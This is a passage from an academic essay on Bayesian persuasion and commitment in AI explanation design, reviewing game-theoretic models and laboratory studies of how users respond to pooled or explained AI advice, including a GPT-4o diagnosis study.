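With any less credibility, no announcement can make the strong explanation worth following, so acceptance drops from 63 percent to zero. The user gains nothing on average in every row, because the designer always makes as many doubtful cases look clear as he can without losing the user's acceptance.

How often the rule can fail without losing users' trust depends on how strict they are. If their threshold is 0.9, the slack is only 0.02, and the borderline and poor cases together would use up 0.30. Trust then collapses if the rule fails in more than one case in 15. A tool for high-stakes decisions would therefore need much more reliable commitment than one for casual recommendations.

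Where the lapses occur also matters. Breaking the rule in clear cases changes nothing, because those cases get the strong explanation anyway. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their result to credibility that varies with the state. With the three-tier tool, a designer who broke the rule only in poor cases could do so in 48 percent of them before users gave up.

Sudden losses of trust are common in these models. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that one happens for some prior and some level of credibility unless the sender would get his favourite outcome in every state even if he revealed the truth. But they also show that this rarely happens right next to full commitment, so a sender whose credibility is very close to 1 usually gets almost the full-commitment payoff.

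Lower credibility can even help the receiver if she has more than two options. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one (1) if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none (0) if it is below 1/4. A doctor who can treat a patient, order a further test or do nothing faces a similar choice.

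With full credibility, the leader asks for a report that moves the firm's belief to either 3/4 or 1/4. It invests 2 or 1, for an average of 1.5, and makes an average profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If credibility is only 2/3, the leader has to ask for a report that reveals the truth. The bank gives good news whenever the economy is good, and also when the economy is bad and the leader interferes, which happens one time in six. Good news then means a probability of

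(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4,

which is just enough for a large investment. The average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3, because it now avoids investing when the report is bad. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. If credibility falls below 2/3, the leader can do no better than a small investment every time.

An unannounced software update is a lapse of this kind. A user who reads an explanation has to judge how likely it is that the version that produced it follows the announced rule. The designer gains credibility by freezing a version, publishing an identifier for it and letting an outsider check that the running system matches. The three-tier example suggests that such checks needn't be perfect, and that the designer should be willing to pay for them because he is the one who loses if users don't trust him.

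The model covers a single message, so it leaves out the protection that daily users get from counting how often a tool shows them the strong explanation. Under the designer's best policy, the chance of seeing 20 strong explanations in a row is about 1 in 200. If the designer switched to showing the strong explanation every time, an attentive user would soon suspect it.

### When users can count the labels

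Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, start from the observation that outsiders often can't check how a school grades or how an agency rates bonds, but can see how many students get an A or how many bonds get the top rating. In their model, the sender can secretly depart from his announced policy only if each message still appears as often as he promised. A policy is credible if no such departure would benefit him, given how the receiver responds to the messages.

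Their two main examples use the same numbers as the courtroom example but have opposite results. In the first, 30 of a dealer's 100 cars are good, and customers buy only if a car is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The dealer's best policy under full commitment is to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Suppose every sale is worth 2 to him, an unsold good car is worth 1, and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. He earns 120 under this policy. If he instead fails all the good cars and passes 60 bad ones, the pass rate is the same, but he earns 150. Customers who can see only the pass rate should expect him to do this, so they buy nothing.

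In the second example, a school has 30 strong students out of 100. The school gains 2 from placing a strong student in a job and 1 from placing a weak one. Its best policy is to pass the strong students and 30 of the weak ones. Any change that leaves the pass rate the same would replace strong students with weak ones and reduce the school's gain, so employers can rely on the policy.

A designer who values every acceptance equally is between these two examples. If he gives strong explanations in 764 of every thousand cases and all 764 are accepted, he earns the same whichever cases those are. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when the sender cares only about what the receiver does. The designer could then achieve the same result as with full commitment by publishing how often each label appears and keeping to those numbers.

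This depends on the designer being exactly indifferent, and a small change in his payoffs can undo it. Suppose again that poor cases pay him 4 instead of 1. His best policy under full commitment then pools the clear cases with some of the poor ones, and the pool contains 54.5 percent of all cases. If users see only that percentage, he can secretly replace clear cases in the pool with the remaining poor ones, gaining 3 per swap. Once every poor case has the strong explanation, the pool's quality has fallen to 0.54.

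Under any policy, the designer gains from such a swap whenever the accepted pool contains a clear or borderline case and leaves out a poor one. A credible pool would therefore have to include every poor case, which takes 0.165 of slack, but only 0.08 is available, so users accept nothing. The commission on poor cases doesn't have to be 4 for this to happen, because the designer has the same incentive if it is only 1 percent higher than on other cases.

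A small penalty for errors has the opposite effect. Suppose the designer loses 0.5 each time an accepted recommendation turns out to be wrong. His best policy stays the same, but swapping a clear case for a poor one now lowers his average payoff by 0.375. Lin and Liu prove more generally that if the receiver has only two options, and higher states make both sides favor the same option more strongly, the sender can achieve the full-commitment result even though the receiver sees only the frequencies. Someone deciding whether to trust published label frequencies therefore first needs to find out which accepted recommendations earn the designer most.

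Lin and Liu also apply the idea to a used-car market in which buyers compete and prices adjust. A seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car, because buyers would then pay what each car was worth to them. But if buyers see only how often each message appears, he can't credibly tell them anything that would earn him more than staying silent. A lack of commitment can therefore prevent honest disclosure as well as pooling.

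Their main model assumes an unlimited number of cases, so chance doesn't affect the frequencies. They show that the results hold approximately for large finite samples if the sender has a fixed quota of each message. The number of cases matters for software because small departures from the rule are hard to detect. If the designer of the three-tier tool gave the strong explanation to 30 percent of poor cases instead of 21 percent, it would appear in 79 percent of all cases instead of 76.4. One user would need a record of about 1,100 cases to detect that difference at two standard errors. The supplier might record that many across all its customers in a day, so a published total is much more useful than each user's own count. But the total has to cover the cases a given user sees. If the designer can set a different rule for each customer, he can keep the total constant while changing what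 any one of them gets.

### Explanations the user never sees

A designer can follow his announced rule exactly and still mislead people by doing extra work in private. Suppose a language model writes the explanations, its output varies from run to run, and it gives a poor case a strong explanation in 21 percent of runs. If the designer reruns the model once whenever the first explanation is weak, 38 percent of poor cases end up with a strong one. The quality of the pool falls to 0.72, even though every explanation came from the approved model.

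The harm comes from users' uncertainty about the number of runs. If everybody knows that each case gets up to two runs, the designer can adjust the model so that a poor case has an 11 percent chance of a strong explanation on each run. About 21 percent of poor cases then get one, as in the original policy, and users can keep accepting. If the designer might secretly make 20 runs, a poor case has about a 91 percent chance of getting a strong explanation, and the pool's quality could be as low as 0.63.

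*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a general version of this problem. The sender publicly commits to one experiment, and the receiver sees its result. The sender may then run further experiments in private and reveal only the results he likes. He knows how many he can run, but the receiver may not. The motivating example is drug trials, where companies must register some trials in advance but may run others after a drug is approved. Even a legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee disclosure, since the paper cites a finding that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials reported results within a year, as the law required.

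If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender loses nothing. He can run that many uninformative experiments and reveal them all, which proves that he hasn't hidden any results. The software equivalent is a fixed limit on the number of explanations per case and a log of all of them, including those the user didn't see. A log of only the displayed explanations wouldn't prove that none were withheld.

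If the number is unknown, the result depends on whether the sender's best policy leaves him wanting to reveal more. In Dai and colleagues' example, the state is good or bad, and the receiver chooses an action of 0, 2 or 3, which is also the sender's payoff. She chooses 2 once the probability of the good state reaches 1/3, and 3 once it reaches 2/3. If she believes the probability is 1/2, she chooses 2, and the sender gains by running a test that reveals the state and publishing the result only if the state is good. As long as she suspects nothing, her action rises to 3 when the state is good and stays at 2 when it is bad. Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible when the sender can gain in this way. Once she suspects a hidden test, she takes silence as a bad sign, and the original policy stops working.

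The courtroom example doesn't have this problem. After an incriminating result, the judge convicts, and the prosecutor can't hope for more. After the other result, she knows the defendant is innocent, and no further test can change that. Dai and colleagues show that such cases always have an equilibrium in which the sender gets his full-commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about hidden experiments. The same reasoning applies to the three-tier tool. Users already accept every case in the pool, and extra explanations proving that a refused case is poor wouldn't get it accepted.

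This would change if the private work could uncover new facts. One in five poor recommendations is right, so if the designer could order a second scan and mention it only when it supported the recommendation, he would have a reason to run hidden tests in every poor case.

A mix of strict and lenient users creates the problem even without new facts. When between 21.4 and 50 percent of users are strict, the designer's best policy has two levels of strong explanation, and only lenient users accept cases at the lower level. Some of those cases are clear, and if the designer could privately generate proof of this and show it, strict users would accept them too. He would therefore want to remove the clear cases from the lower level one by one. The borderline cases left behind would have only a 0.60 probability of being right, so even lenient users would refuse them. More complicated policies therefore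 tend to need stronger commitment than the simple pool.

Dai and colleagues calculate how much the sender loses in a simple case. Suppose the good state has probability 0.2 in the example with actions 0, 2 and 3, and the sender is equally likely to be able to run one extra experiment or none. By their formula, he gets at most 1.05 on average. He would get 1.2 with full commitment and 0.6 with full disclosure, so the possibility of hidden experiments removes at least a quarter of what he could gain by withholding information. With other numbers, he can lose nearly all of that gain. If the receiver is nearly certain how many experiments the sender can run, the sender gets almost the full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

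Even when the best equilibrium is good for the sender, others may not be. If the receiver thinks that any number of extra experiments is possible, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything from the start. Dai and colleagues explain why in an earlier version of the paper. However many results the sender publishes, the receiver can suspect that he is hiding one more, and that it contains the worst news still possible. For the three-tier tool, full disclosure would mean acceptance of 40 percent and the full gain of 0.08 for the user. A designer who can regenerate explanations without limit could therefore face users who treat anything less than full disclosure as bad news. This would give him good reason to limit himself publicly, though users would have good reason to prefer that he didn't.

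The result depends on users believing conclusive evidence. Dai and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 paper by Arieli and Stewart, in which receivers may hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure, even a belief the evidence contradicts. Under that looser standard, the sender can get his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium. The stricter standard seems more plausible where users can check the evidence themselves.

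### Is commitment realistic for software?

Many readers consider commitment the weakest assumption in the theory of persuasion. Little notes that models built on it have become very common in political science and economics. He thinks these models offer mostly technical insights and don't explain campaigns, partisan media or lobbying particularly well. A lobbyist already knows the facts when she decides what to say in each meeting, and nobody outside the room can tell whether she kept to a rule. Little wants researchers to consider alternatives to commitment models, but he doesn't rule those models out.

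Unlike the lobbyist, the designer of an AI system writes the rule before the cases arrive, and the system applies it to thousands of cases he never looks at. An individual poor case is therefore unlikely to tempt him. Software also leaves records. An outsider can rerun a stored version on old cases and compare the results with what users saw, which nobody can do with a conversation.

But the designer can change the whole rule at once by editing an instruction or moving a cutoff. He will soon see from his acceptance figures whether the change worked, while users may notice nothing. The realistic danger is therefore that he gradually loosens the policy over successive updates, which is harder to detect than a switch to strong explanations everywhere. Freezing the policy permanently would prevent this, but it would also stop him from fixing errors or adapting to a new mix of cases. A more workable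 promise might be to announce each change and publish the label frequencies before and after it.

The main result holds even when the designer's commitment is quite imperfect, which weakens the objection. The designer of the three-tier tool can break his rule in a fifth of cases, provided that users expect it and he announces a stricter rule to compensate. If every acceptance is worth the same to him, published frequencies are enough. Concern for his reputation may restrain him even without a formal promise, and an audit of calibration gives users a reason to trust a score without knowing the rule behind it. Liability for errors can make the strong explanation believable without any commitment.

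The requirement that users know the rule is harder to meet. Wary users won't trust a designer more for privately following a careful policy, because they can judge him only by his incentives. They would expect him to show the strong explanation every time, so they would ignore it. Before they follow advice that pools clear and doubtful cases, they need some evidence of the mix, such as a published rule, an audited score or a long record of results.

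If users don't ask for such evidence, the designer has no reason to commit. The theory without commitment predicts that wary people will refuse, but deceptive explanations can persist because they remain the designer's most profitable choice if most users are naive.

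## Laboratory games that vary commitment and disclosure

The theory predicts that commitment changes both what designers reveal and whether users follow a pooled message. This is hard to test with records of real products, because companies that make binding promises differ from the rest in many other ways. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can vary how tightly the sender is bound while keeping the rest of the game the same.

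### A game with three balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, turned the courtroom example into a guessing game. An urn holds two blue balls and one red ball, and one is drawn at random. The receiver wins $2 if she guesses its colour. The sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. With no information, the receiver should guess blue, just as the uninformed judge acquits.

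Each round has three stages:

- **Commitment.** The sender sets a rule for how often each colour of ball leads to the message "red", the message "blue" or no message.
- **Revision.** He learns the colour of the ball and can privately change what he sends.
- **Guessing.** The receiver sees the rule from the first stage, but not the revision, and makes a guess for each message she might get.

The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the private revision otherwise. Both players know ρ, which corresponds to credibility in the model by Lipnowski and colleagues. The experimenters set it at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and left out the revision stage when it was 1. They also varied what the sender could say. In the unverifiable version, he could send any message, whatever the ball's colour. In the verifiable version, he could only state the true colour or stay silent. The participants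 were 384 New York University undergraduates, who each played one version for 25 paid rounds and were randomly rematched after every round.

In the unverifiable version with full commitment, the theory predicts the courtroom result. The sender says "red" for the red ball and for half of the blue ones, so a ball he calls "red" is red with a probability of exactly one half. If ρ is 0.8, he can make up for his revisions by announcing "red" for only three eighths of the blue balls (0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2). If ρ is 0.2, the receiver has no reason to act on anything he announces.

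In the verifiable version, more commitment should have the opposite effect and make the sender's messages less informative. A sender with little commitment proves every red ball, so silence reveals that a ball is blue. A fully committed sender stays silent for all the red balls and half of the blue ones, so silence could mean either color. This is a demanding test, because a general tendency to be honest, careless or confused would not produce opposite effects in the two versions.

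### What senders did with commitment

The table shows how much information senders gave, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would have made. A correlation of 0 means no useful information, and 1 means full disclosure. The observed figures are for the last ten rounds and come from the 2019 working paper of the same title by Fréchette and colleagues.

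| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved behaviour in the predicted direction in both versions. In the unverifiable version, senders informed receivers about as well with a ρ of 0.8 as with full commitment, which fits the claim that a sender can make up for occasional lapses. But the increase in the unverifiable version was 68 percent of the predicted size, and the decrease in the verifiable version was only 26 percent.

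The clearest evidence is how the same people's choices differed between the two stages. In the unverifiable version with a ρ of 0.8, the announced rules scored 0.43 and the private revisions 0.02. Once senders knew the ball's colour and nobody could see their choice, they mostly sent "red" regardless. In the verifiable version, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders revealed red balls they had promised to keep quiet about.

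Senders varied widely around these averages. Fréchette and colleagues sorted the strategies in the unverifiable version with a ρ of 0.8 into four groups. The largest, with 46 percent of the strategies, was close to the prediction. In another 30 percent, the sender announced that he would say "red" for practically every ball, which gave receivers no reason to believe him. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, because these senders acted as though their announcements in the commitment stage could not bind them.

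In the verifiable version, commitment blindness makes a sender too informative, because without commitment he would prove every red ball. A third of the strategies in that version fit this pattern. Commitment blindness can therefore explain why both effects were smaller than predicted. A dislike of lying can't explain this, because it would have made senders more informative in the unverifiable version, and they were less informative.

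Companies are probably less prone to this mistake than students with 25 rounds of practice, since a company can try several explanation policies on thousands of users and keep the one that gets the most acceptances. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen that gives some support for this. Senders chose from a short list of ready-made rules, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved.

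The shortfall in the unverifiable version also depends on the measure. A rule that leaves the receiver 49 percent sure of red counts as useless in the table, because a Bayesian would still guess blue. Another measure compares the average probability a Bayesian would assign to red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. With full commitment, the predicted gap was 0.25 in both versions. The observed gap was 0.30 in the unverifiable version and 0.69 in the verifiable one. So senders who were free to lie gave about as much information on average as the theory predicts, though some revealed a lot and others almost nothing.

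Senders who couldn't lie gave much more information than predicted on either measure. With full commitment, the ban on lying was predicted to make no difference, but it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new argument for making it harder to misreport information. Applied to AI advice, the argument would favour explanations that users can check. But the extra information came mostly from senders who hadn't worked out how to profit from silence, and commercial designers have a strong incentive to learn how.

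Fréchette and colleagues also tested whether stricter receivers get more information. In one version described in *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022), with full commitment and unverifiable messages, a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents, while a correct guess of blue still paid $2. This raised the receiver's threshold for guessing red from 1/2 to 3/4. The gap in average beliefs should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Senders did respond to the higher threshold, but a significant minority kept using rules that would have persuaded receivers only under the lower one.

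### How receivers treated the pooled message

Receivers responded to how strongly the sender was committed to the announced rule. With unverifiable messages and full commitment, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after a "red" message when the rule implied a probability of red above one half than when it implied one below. With a ρ of 0.2, the difference was only 6 points. Receivers were right to give the announcement little weight then, because four in five messages came from the private revision.

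Receivers were worse at ignoring the message. In preliminary results that Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego presented in 2017, receivers in the unverifiable version with a ρ of 0.2 still guessed red 37 percent of the time after a "red" message, although the message carried almost no information. In theory, this figure should be zero. According to the later supplement, every receiver in this version whose behaviour didn't fit the Bayesian benchmark was too trusting.

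With full commitment, many receivers made the opposite mistake. The supplement describes a simpler version with 70 participants and two messages, "red" and "blue". When the announced rule and the message together made red at least 50 percent likely, receivers should always have guessed red, but they did so only 57 percent of the time. When red was less than 50 percent likely, they guessed it 11 percent of the time.

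The wording of the message also affected receivers' guesses. The rule was on the screen, so a Bayesian would have considered only the probability it implied. But when red was at least 50 percent likely, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent of the time if it was "blue". When red was less than 50 percent likely, they guessed it 21 and 5 percent of the time, respectively. This suggests that a confident-sounding label can lead some people to accept a claim even when they know how little the label means.

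Given these numbers, a sender gains less from commitment than theory predicts. In theory, full commitment should let him win two thirds of the time instead of never. In practice, a sender with a ρ of 0.2 who always said "red" would have won about 37 percent of the time. With full commitment, his best rule would have produced the message "red" in about 58 percent of rounds. If receivers followed that message 62 percent of the time, he would have won about 36 percent of rounds with it. He would therefore have gained little or nothing by committing. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different versions of the game, but it supports the earlier worry that a designer with enough trusting users has little reason to commit.

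Most individual receivers were more consistent than the averages suggest. In the two-message version, 89 percent of them made more than four fifths of their guesses as if they were applying a fixed threshold. But the thresholds varied widely. Only a quarter of receivers were within 5 percentage points of the threshold that the same data would have implied for a Bayesian, and the rest included both sceptical and gullible people. The theory treats all receivers as identical because they faced the same payoffs, but they behaved like the mix of strict and lenient users in the earlier examples.

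As in those examples, the variation makes it profitable to reveal more. Fréchette and colleagues estimated what a sender would earn from different rules against the receivers they observed. In the unverifiable version with full commitment, the best rule had a correlation of 0.60 instead of the predicted 0.50. Under that rule, the sender says "red" for about 37 percent of the blue balls instead of half, so a "red" message is correct 57 percent of the time. Some pooling still earned more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than saying nothing. The theory's main result therefore held with real receivers, though the best pool was smaller than predicted.

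The experiment mixed partners at random and varied ρ in a controlled way, so it is reasonable to conclude that commitment caused these differences. Their size among users of an AI tool is less certain. The receivers saw the sender's rule before every guess, knew the exact odds and knew that the sender wanted them to guess red. AI users rarely have any of this information, so they may trust or distrust a message for reasons the game leaves out.

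### How far people depart from Bayes' rule

Receivers in a game like this might guess badly because they misread the sender's motives or because they are bad at using probabilities. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, separated these two causes by removing the human sender. They recruited 400 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each 20 questions about two urns, X and Y.

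In every question, the worker knew how likely each urn was to be chosen and what share of its balls were red. She then saw a ball from the chosen urn and guessed which urn it was, earning 3 cents for a correct answer. Urn X had a prior probability of 40 percent for one group of workers and 20 percent for the other. Tang and Ho chose the mix of balls so that, in both groups, a worker who saw a red ball should believe the probability of X was 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. So the two groups should have made the same guesses at each of these probabilities, and everyone should have switched from guessing Y to guessing X at 0.5.

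The share of workers who chose X rose gradually with the correct belief, and it differed between the two groups even when the correct belief was the same. So the workers weren't updating as Bayes' rule requires, and they weren't always choosing the better option.

Tang and Ho's alternative model allows for both errors. The worker's belief lies somewhere between the correct posterior and a reference point that depends on the prior. Given a belief μ that the urn is X, she chooses X with probability

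e^(βμ) / (e^(βμ) + e^(β(1 − μ))),

where β measures how sensitive she is to the payoffs. If β is very large, this is the sharp step that the theory assumes. If it is small, she often picks the worse option, especially when the two are nearly equal. The model also lets some workers guess at random, and Tang and Ho gave the Bayesian model the same allowance to keep the comparison fair.

They then tested both models on data not used for fitting. The alternative model had an error (a sum of squared differences) of 0.051 for the group with the 20 percent prior and 0.042 for the other group. The Bayesian model had an error of 0.123 for both groups. Since the test used new data, the alternative model's extra parameters can't easily explain its advantage.

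The difference matters to a sender because the best design under the Bayesian model puts his pool exactly at the threshold, where real people are least predictable. For the group with the 40 percent prior, the design that would have won the most guesses of X made the red ball 60 to 70 percent reliable instead of 50 percent. Fréchette and colleagues found the same kind of adjustment, but a smaller one.

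The three-tier tool shows how much such users could change the designer's choice. Suppose that a user's chance of accepting follows a curve of the same shape, and that she accepts half the time when a pool's quality is 0.75 and 95 percent of the time when it is 0.95.

| Explanation policy | Quality of the cases with the strong explanation | Overall acceptance by a Bayesian user | Overall acceptance by a user who follows the curve |
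|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, borderline and about a fifth of the poor cases pooled | 0.75 | 76.4% | 38% |
| Clear and borderline cases pooled | 0.80 | 70% | 47% |
| Full disclosure | 0.95 | 40% | 41% |

The policy that was best for the designer when he faced a Bayesian user is now the worst of the three for him, slightly behind full disclosure. He does better by leaving out the poor cases, which gives the user an average gain of about 0.02 instead of zero. Her mistakes protect her a little because they force him to keep a safety margin, but he still has no reason to separate borderline cases from clear ones.

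It is hard to know how steep the curve would be outside the laboratory. Workers earning 3 cents a question may not concentrate, and a doctor with a patient to look after would have much more reason to. But the workers had all the numbers in front of them, while the doctor would have to guess most of hers. Tang and Ho note that their task is abstract and presented the information in only one way. An AI explanation that gives reasons in words might produce quite different errors.

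### A market in which good and bad systems share a label

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to AI advice. Participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed signs of cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, whether the participant or an AI system gave it.

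High-quality systems were right 90 percent of the time, and low-quality ones, called "lemons", were right 15 percent of the time. Each system had an accuracy score from an outside test. All the high-quality systems scored about 90 percent, but so did a third of the lemons, whose poor training data made them fail on real cases. The other lemons scored about 65 percent. A score of about 90 percent was therefore a pooled message, although it described a whole system rather than a single case.

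The experimenters put three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others saw the accuracy scores as well. A further group, which faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. The payoffs in the design imply the following success rates for someone who hands a decision over:

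| Lemons among the ten systems | Success rate when choosing any system | Success rate when choosing among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that participants would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. At that accuracy, a rational person would delegate with three lemons even without seeing the scores. With six, she would delegate only if she could see them, and with nine she would refuse even the high scorers. The experimenters didn't tell participants the number of lemons, but those who saw the scores could work it out. They knew that a third of lemons scored high, so six low scores meant nine lemons.

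Participants who saw only names reacted too weakly to the number of lemons, so they delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. They learned only slowly from feedback after each decision. Those who saw the scores were good at avoiding the low-scoring systems, and their results improved substantially with three or six lemons. Erlei and colleagues report that the improvement was enough to offset twice as many lemons. The benefit was smaller with nine lemons.

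The scores did not change how often people delegated. A Bayesian would have delegated more with six lemons, where the scores turned delegation from a losing choice into a winning one, and stopped delegating with nine, where even a high score meant failure in two cases out of three. People used the scores to choose between systems but not to decide whether any was worth using. This mistake helps a designer who pools, because users who compare labels without asking how many bad cases share the best one impose only a weak obedience constraint on him.

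The experiment tests only how receivers respond, because nobody in it profited from the labels. The experimenters fixed the share of lemons with high scores at one third, but a seller who saw that people rarely discounted the score would try to raise that share.

Under full disclosure, participants who could identify the good system with certainty avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to it, even though it was right 90 percent of the time. They earned about 20 percent less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. On average, these participants did no better than those who saw only accuracy scores in the market with three lemons, where the best available choice was right about 81 percent of the time. If a regulator required the three-tier tool to disclose everything, acceptance might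 therefore fall below the predicted 40 percent, as users might reject some of the clear cases as well as the doubtful ones.

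## Experiments with AI explanations

AI systems usually give users sentences of reasons instead of labels such as "red", and users rarely see the rule and the odds that players in the laboratory games could see. The theory says users should judge an explanation by asking how often recommendations that come with such an explanation are right, but these differences make it harder to tell whether they do.

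Several experiments give some participants a bare recommendation and others a recommendation with reasons, which allows a partial test of whether explanations make doubtful and clear cases look alike. If a system explains every recommendation, and its explanations of wrong recommendations read just like its explanations of right ones, a rational user learns nothing about the particular case from an explanation. She should therefore accept recommendations as often as she would without one. If explanations instead raise acceptance of wrong recommendations about as much as acceptance of right ones, they have persuaded her without informing her.

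### Medical students and explained diagnoses

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student diagnosed 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities, and accurate answers also increased a donation to charity.

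The experimenters randomly gave each student one of four kinds of advice. The advice either named a single diagnosis or gave probabilities for several, and it came with or without clinical reasons. In pilot testing, the model's advice was right 73.4 percent of the time. The table shows the average final probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
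|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

According to these figures, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The paper's abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, and its text gives 6.0 and 4.4. The paper reads like a draft in other places too, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

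The explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. If the gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong did not change, explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right in fewer than 44 percent of cases, or 52 percent with the abstract's figures. They would clearly do harm among the three-tier tool's poor cases, where the recommendation is right only 20 percent of the time.

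Students who started with the correct diagnosis and then got wrong advice lost the most. On average, they first assigned the correct diagnosis 80 percent, but this fell to 36 percent after a recommendation without an explanation and to 21 percent after an explained one. Most of the drop therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the explanation added to it. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis gained in a similar way from correct advice, assigning the correct diagnosis 75 percent without an explanation and 88 percent with one.

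### How implied accuracy works

These results show that explanations changed people's opinions, but not whether they changed them too much. To measure that, Khanna and colleagues calculate how accurate the AI would have to be for a student's change of mind to be correct, which they call the implied accuracy.

Let p be the probability that the student first gives to the diagnosis the AI goes on to recommend, and let μ be the AI's accuracy. Khanna and colleagues assume that the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong diagnoses. If the patient has some other condition, the AI will therefore recommend this diagnosis with probability (1 − μ)/4. By Bayes' rule, the student's new probability should be

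pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4).

For example, a student who starts at 40 percent and knows that the AI is right 73.4 percent of the time should move to 88 percent. Suppose she moves to 95 percent instead. Writing δ for the probability she reports, and solving the same equation for μ, gives

μ = (δ(1 − p)/4) / (p(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)/4) = 0.1425 / (0.02 + 0.1425) = 0.877.

She has treated the AI as if it were right about 88 percent of the time. Khanna and colleagues did this calculation for every decision and averaged the results.

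| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the true 73.4 percent. Weighted by the number of decisions, the average is 81.7 percent without explanations and 85.8 percent with them. Students overrated advice without explanations by about 8 points, and explanations added about 4 more. The gap between right and wrong advice grew only from 8.1 to 9.0 points, so the explanations gave students little help in telling the two apart.

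A high implied accuracy can be reasonable. If an explanation lets a student see that a recommendation is sound, she should trust that recommendation more than the system's average record would justify. This could account for some of the 88.2 percent but not the 79.2 percent, because a student who was good at spotting unsound advice would have trusted the wrong recommendations less than average.

The calculation's assumptions could bias its estimate of over-reliance in either direction. The estimate is too low if the AI's mistakes tend to be plausible ones, because its agreement with a student's favourite diagnosis is then weaker evidence than the formula allows for. The estimate is too high if students simply grew more confident on thinking about a case a second time, because that added confidence is counted as trust in the AI.

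The paper's description of the procedure also doesn't mention telling students that the AI was right 73.4 percent of the time. They may have started with too high a guess of its accuracy and updated sensibly from there. Users of real products often don't know an AI's accuracy, so the finding still matters for them, but it doesn't show that people would overrate advice from an AI whose accuracy they knew.

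Implied accuracy also depended on the form of the advice. When the AI was wrong, implied accuracy was 80.0 percent if it named a single diagnosis, 71.7 percent if it gave probabilities without reasons, and 79.7 percent if it gave probabilities with reasons. Adding reasons therefore cancelled nearly all of the benefit of giving probabilities. The 73.4 percent benchmark fits the probability format less well, since the student can already see the model's confidence from the probabilities. A rule that required both confidence scores and written reasons might therefore produce less caution than one that required only the scores.

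### Pooling past the rational limit

The obedience constraint limits a designer only if users judge the average quality of a pool correctly. Suppose the user of the three-tier tool overrates every pool by as much as these students overrated GPT-4o. She still wants a 0.75 chance of being right, but she'll accept a pool whose true quality is well below that, so the designer can add more poor cases.

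| How much the user overrates the pool | Lowest true quality she accepts | Acceptance | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 cases | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.75 | 76.4% | 191 | 0 |
| 8.3 points, as with bare advice | 0.667 | 89.9% | 299 | −0.07 |
| 12.4 points, as with explained advice | 0.626 | 98.6% | 369 | −0.12 |

In the last row, the designer can give the strong explanation to practically every case. The user would be better off without the tool.

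This is an extrapolation, because Khanna and colleagues studied one system at one level of accuracy and didn't lower its accuracy to see when students would stop believing it. The students reported probabilities and didn't have to accept or refuse recommendations. A user who saw a third of the recommendations fail might correct her opinion before the designer got that far.

Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a cutoff. They estimate that such policies are worth 25 to 40 percent more than explaining everything. Users who knew the policy could infer that a case with an explanation was fairly clear and treat a missing explanation as a warning. But a designer paid for acceptances would lower the cutoff until users were about to stop accepting explained recommendations, which would recreate the pooling policy.

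### Written reasons in an innovation contest

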